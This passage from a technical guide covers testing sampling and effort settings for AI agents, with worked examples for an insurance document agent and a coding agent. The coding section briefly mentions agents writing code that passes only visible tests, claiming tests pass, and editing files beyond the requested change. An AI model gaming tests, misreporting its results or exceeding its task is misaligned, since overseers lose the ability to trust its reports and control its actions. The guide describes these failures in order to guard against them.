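The settings recommended by a model's developers are a sensible starting point, since the developers have probably tested the model most at those settings. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, recommended temperatures ranged from 0.2 for Devstral-2 to 1.0 for DeepSWE, and a temperature that suits one model may not suit a further-trained version of it. A temperature of 0 can do far worse than the recommended value, as it did for DeepSWE, even though it looks cautious.

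Developers should send sampling values explicitly. OpenRouter's *Parameters* states that the service uses a temperature of 1.0 when a request doesn't set one. Someone who left the temperature unset for Devstral-2, expecting the recommended 0.2, could get a much more random agent.

### A procedure for testing settings

Before comparing settings, the developer should confirm that they take effect and record the exact model name the server returns. The test tasks should resemble the agent's real work and include some that it can't complete, such as questions whose answers are missing from the sources. Google also advises testing each component of a complex agent separately. This helps the developer see where a sampling setting has an effect, because a better score for the whole agent could come from the search step, the note-taking or the final report.

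The developer does the first set of runs with the recommended values, then changes one setting at a time. On a hosted model, this will usually be the effort level. On an open-weight model, it could be the temperature, tested at one value below the recommendation and perhaps one above it, with top-p unchanged. Temperature and top-p interact, so it's worth rechecking any promising result with a different top-p.

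Every setting needs repeated runs, often nine or more to detect a 2-point difference on a benchmark of 500 tasks. If the runs alternate between settings, instead of finishing one setting before starting the next, a change at the provider, such as Google rerouting a model halfway through, affects both settings equally.

A single overall score can hide the effects that matter, so it makes sense to keep at least five.

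| Score | What to count |
|---|---|
| Fabrication | Specific answers to unanswerable questions, and claims that no source supports |
| Grounding | Facts in the sources that the agent reports correctly |
| Task success | pass@1, and pass^k if every run has to succeed |
| Loops | Runs that repeat a failed action or reach a length or step limit |
| Cost | Tokens, time and the human work needed after a failure |

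The cost of handling failures can change which effort setting is cheaper. Suppose medium effort costs $0.40 a task and succeeds 60% of the time, while high effort costs $0.60 and succeeds 75% of the time. Medium effort is cheaper per success, at $0.67 against $0.80. But if a person has to spend $5 worth of time on each failure, high effort is cheaper, at an average of $1.85 per task against $2.40.

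Trying many settings and keeping the best exaggerates its advantage, because its high score was probably partly luck. Choosing the setting on one half of the tasks and reporting its score on the other half corrects for this. A live trial can follow, for which Google suggests running the old and new versions side by side and revising the offline tests if the live results differ greatly from them. The whole procedure has to be repeated when the model changes. For example, Anthropic advises comparing effort levels again for Opus 5 because the same level now produces a different amount of thinking.

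### An agent that must say when a fact is missing

An insurance company's agent might answer employees' questions about policy documents. Some documents don't contain the answer, and an invented figure could lead to a wrongly paid claim. The most useful changes for this agent are to its output format and instructions.

The schema should allow "not stated" as an answer, and require a page number and a short quotation for any other answer. The scaffold can then check that the quotation appears on that page. This catches invented quotations at any temperature, although the agent can still quote a real sentence and misread it.

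The instruction needs careful wording. In an example prompt in its Gemini 3 guide, Google tells the model to rely only on the supplied text, infer nothing, and report that information is unavailable if the text doesn't contain it. But the guide also includes a warning that a broad "do not infer" can stop the model from doing basic arithmetic or combining facts from different parts of a document. The strict version suits questions such as "What is the deductible?". For "What will this customer pay over three years?", Google's other wording is better because it permits calculation, but only from the supplied text. Google also suggests having the model first check, as a separate step, whether the information exists and stop if it doesn't.

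Suppose the company tests such an instruction on 200 questions that the documents answer and 100 that they don't.

| Result | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, correct | 180 | 168 |
| Answerable, wrong | 8 | 4 |
| Answerable, "not stated" | 12 | 28 |
| Unanswerable, "not stated" | 80 | 94 |
| Unanswerable, invented answer | 20 | 6 |

The two versions are almost equally accurate, with 260 and 262 right responses out of 300. But if the company wants an answer only when the agent is at least 90% likely to be right, it can use Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule, which at that threshold deducts 9 points for each error. The first version then scores −72 and the second 78. An employee who has to look up 16 more answers by hand may still find the second version annoying, and a company with less at stake could set a lower threshold.

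Even a perfect result is weak evidence if the test has few questions. If the agent invents no answers to n unanswerable questions, its true rate of inventing answers could still be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). That limit is 5% after 60 questions and 1% after 300.

With an open-weight model, the company can also compare the recommended temperature with a lower one, because the published averages are too close together to show in advance which will work better. It should watch for responses that reach the length limit, which in Roig's tests were most common at temperature 0 with long documents. The lower temperature is worth using if it reduces invented answers on the company's own questions without causing loops.

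### A coding agent that can run tests

A coding agent can tolerate more randomness because tests can reject many of its bad attempts. The recommended temperature is therefore the obvious starting point, and choosing temperature 0 instead requires evidence that it works better.

The scaffold can start a second attempt from a clean copy of the code whenever the tests fail. Comparing pass@1 with pass@2 shows how much this helps an agent and whether the money would be better spent on higher effort. For long-running coding work, Anthropic suggests "xhigh" effort and a limit of at least 64,000 output tokens, so that the model has room to think and act.

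The scaffold should run the final tests itself and attach the results to the agent's report, so nobody has to rely on the agent's claim that all tests pass. Some tests should stay hidden from the agent, because it may write code that satisfies only the ones it can see.

Old instructions to check everything twice may now waste tokens and time. Anthropic says that Claude Opus 5 verifies its work without being asked and that leftover instructions to do so cause it to check too much. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can run broader tests than a small change needs, and suggests telling it to repeat tests only after new changes, failures or unresolved concerns. Reducing these extra checks doesn't replace the scaffold's own final check.

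Tests won't catch the problem the forum user complained about, so the developer should also count the edits outside the requested change. If there are too many and the agent runs on a hosted model, the developer can't lower the temperature but can still narrow the instruction, change the effort level, or add a scaffold rule that requires approval for changes to other files.

Agents need a separate safeguard against loops. If the same command fails three times with the same output, the scaffold can add a note about the repetition or restart from a clean copy. With greedy decoding, the restart also needs to include the note.

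### When exact repeatability is worth its cost

For most audits, a complete record is more useful than being able to regenerate the output. An auditor who asks why an agent approved a payment on 3 March needs the prompt, the tool replies, the model name and the action from that day. Software can replay this record exactly without calling the model, so the sampling settings don't affect the replay.

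Records from hosted models have gaps. On recent Claude models, Anthropic's API leaves out the text of the model's thinking by default, though developers can request a summary. For Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic also ties the thinking to the account that produced it. If an outside auditor sends the saved conversation from an unlinked account, the API drops the thinking and the model continues without it.

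Debugging more often requires running the model again. When a developer restarts an agent many times to see whether an error was an unlucky draw, exact repeatability would make the test useless because every restart would give the same result. On Fable 5.2, such restarts work as long as the earlier conversation is unchanged. If the developer edits an old tool reply and keeps the thinking that came after it, the API returns an error, so the run has to restart from the edit.

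Repeatable output is worth the extra effort when a developer wants to change one part of the scaffold and be certain that the model didn't cause any difference in the results. It also helps if a regulator or court might ask a company to reproduce a decision. Repeatable output requires an open-weight model on the company's own servers, with batch-invariant serving, the same hardware and software, fixed seeds if the model samples, and recorded tool replies.

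Turning on repeatable mode only after a failure may not reproduce the error, because the original run used ordinary code with slightly different rounding and the agent could take different steps this time. A company that needs to reproduce particular decisions must run them in repeatable mode from the start, but can leave the rest of its traffic on the faster server.
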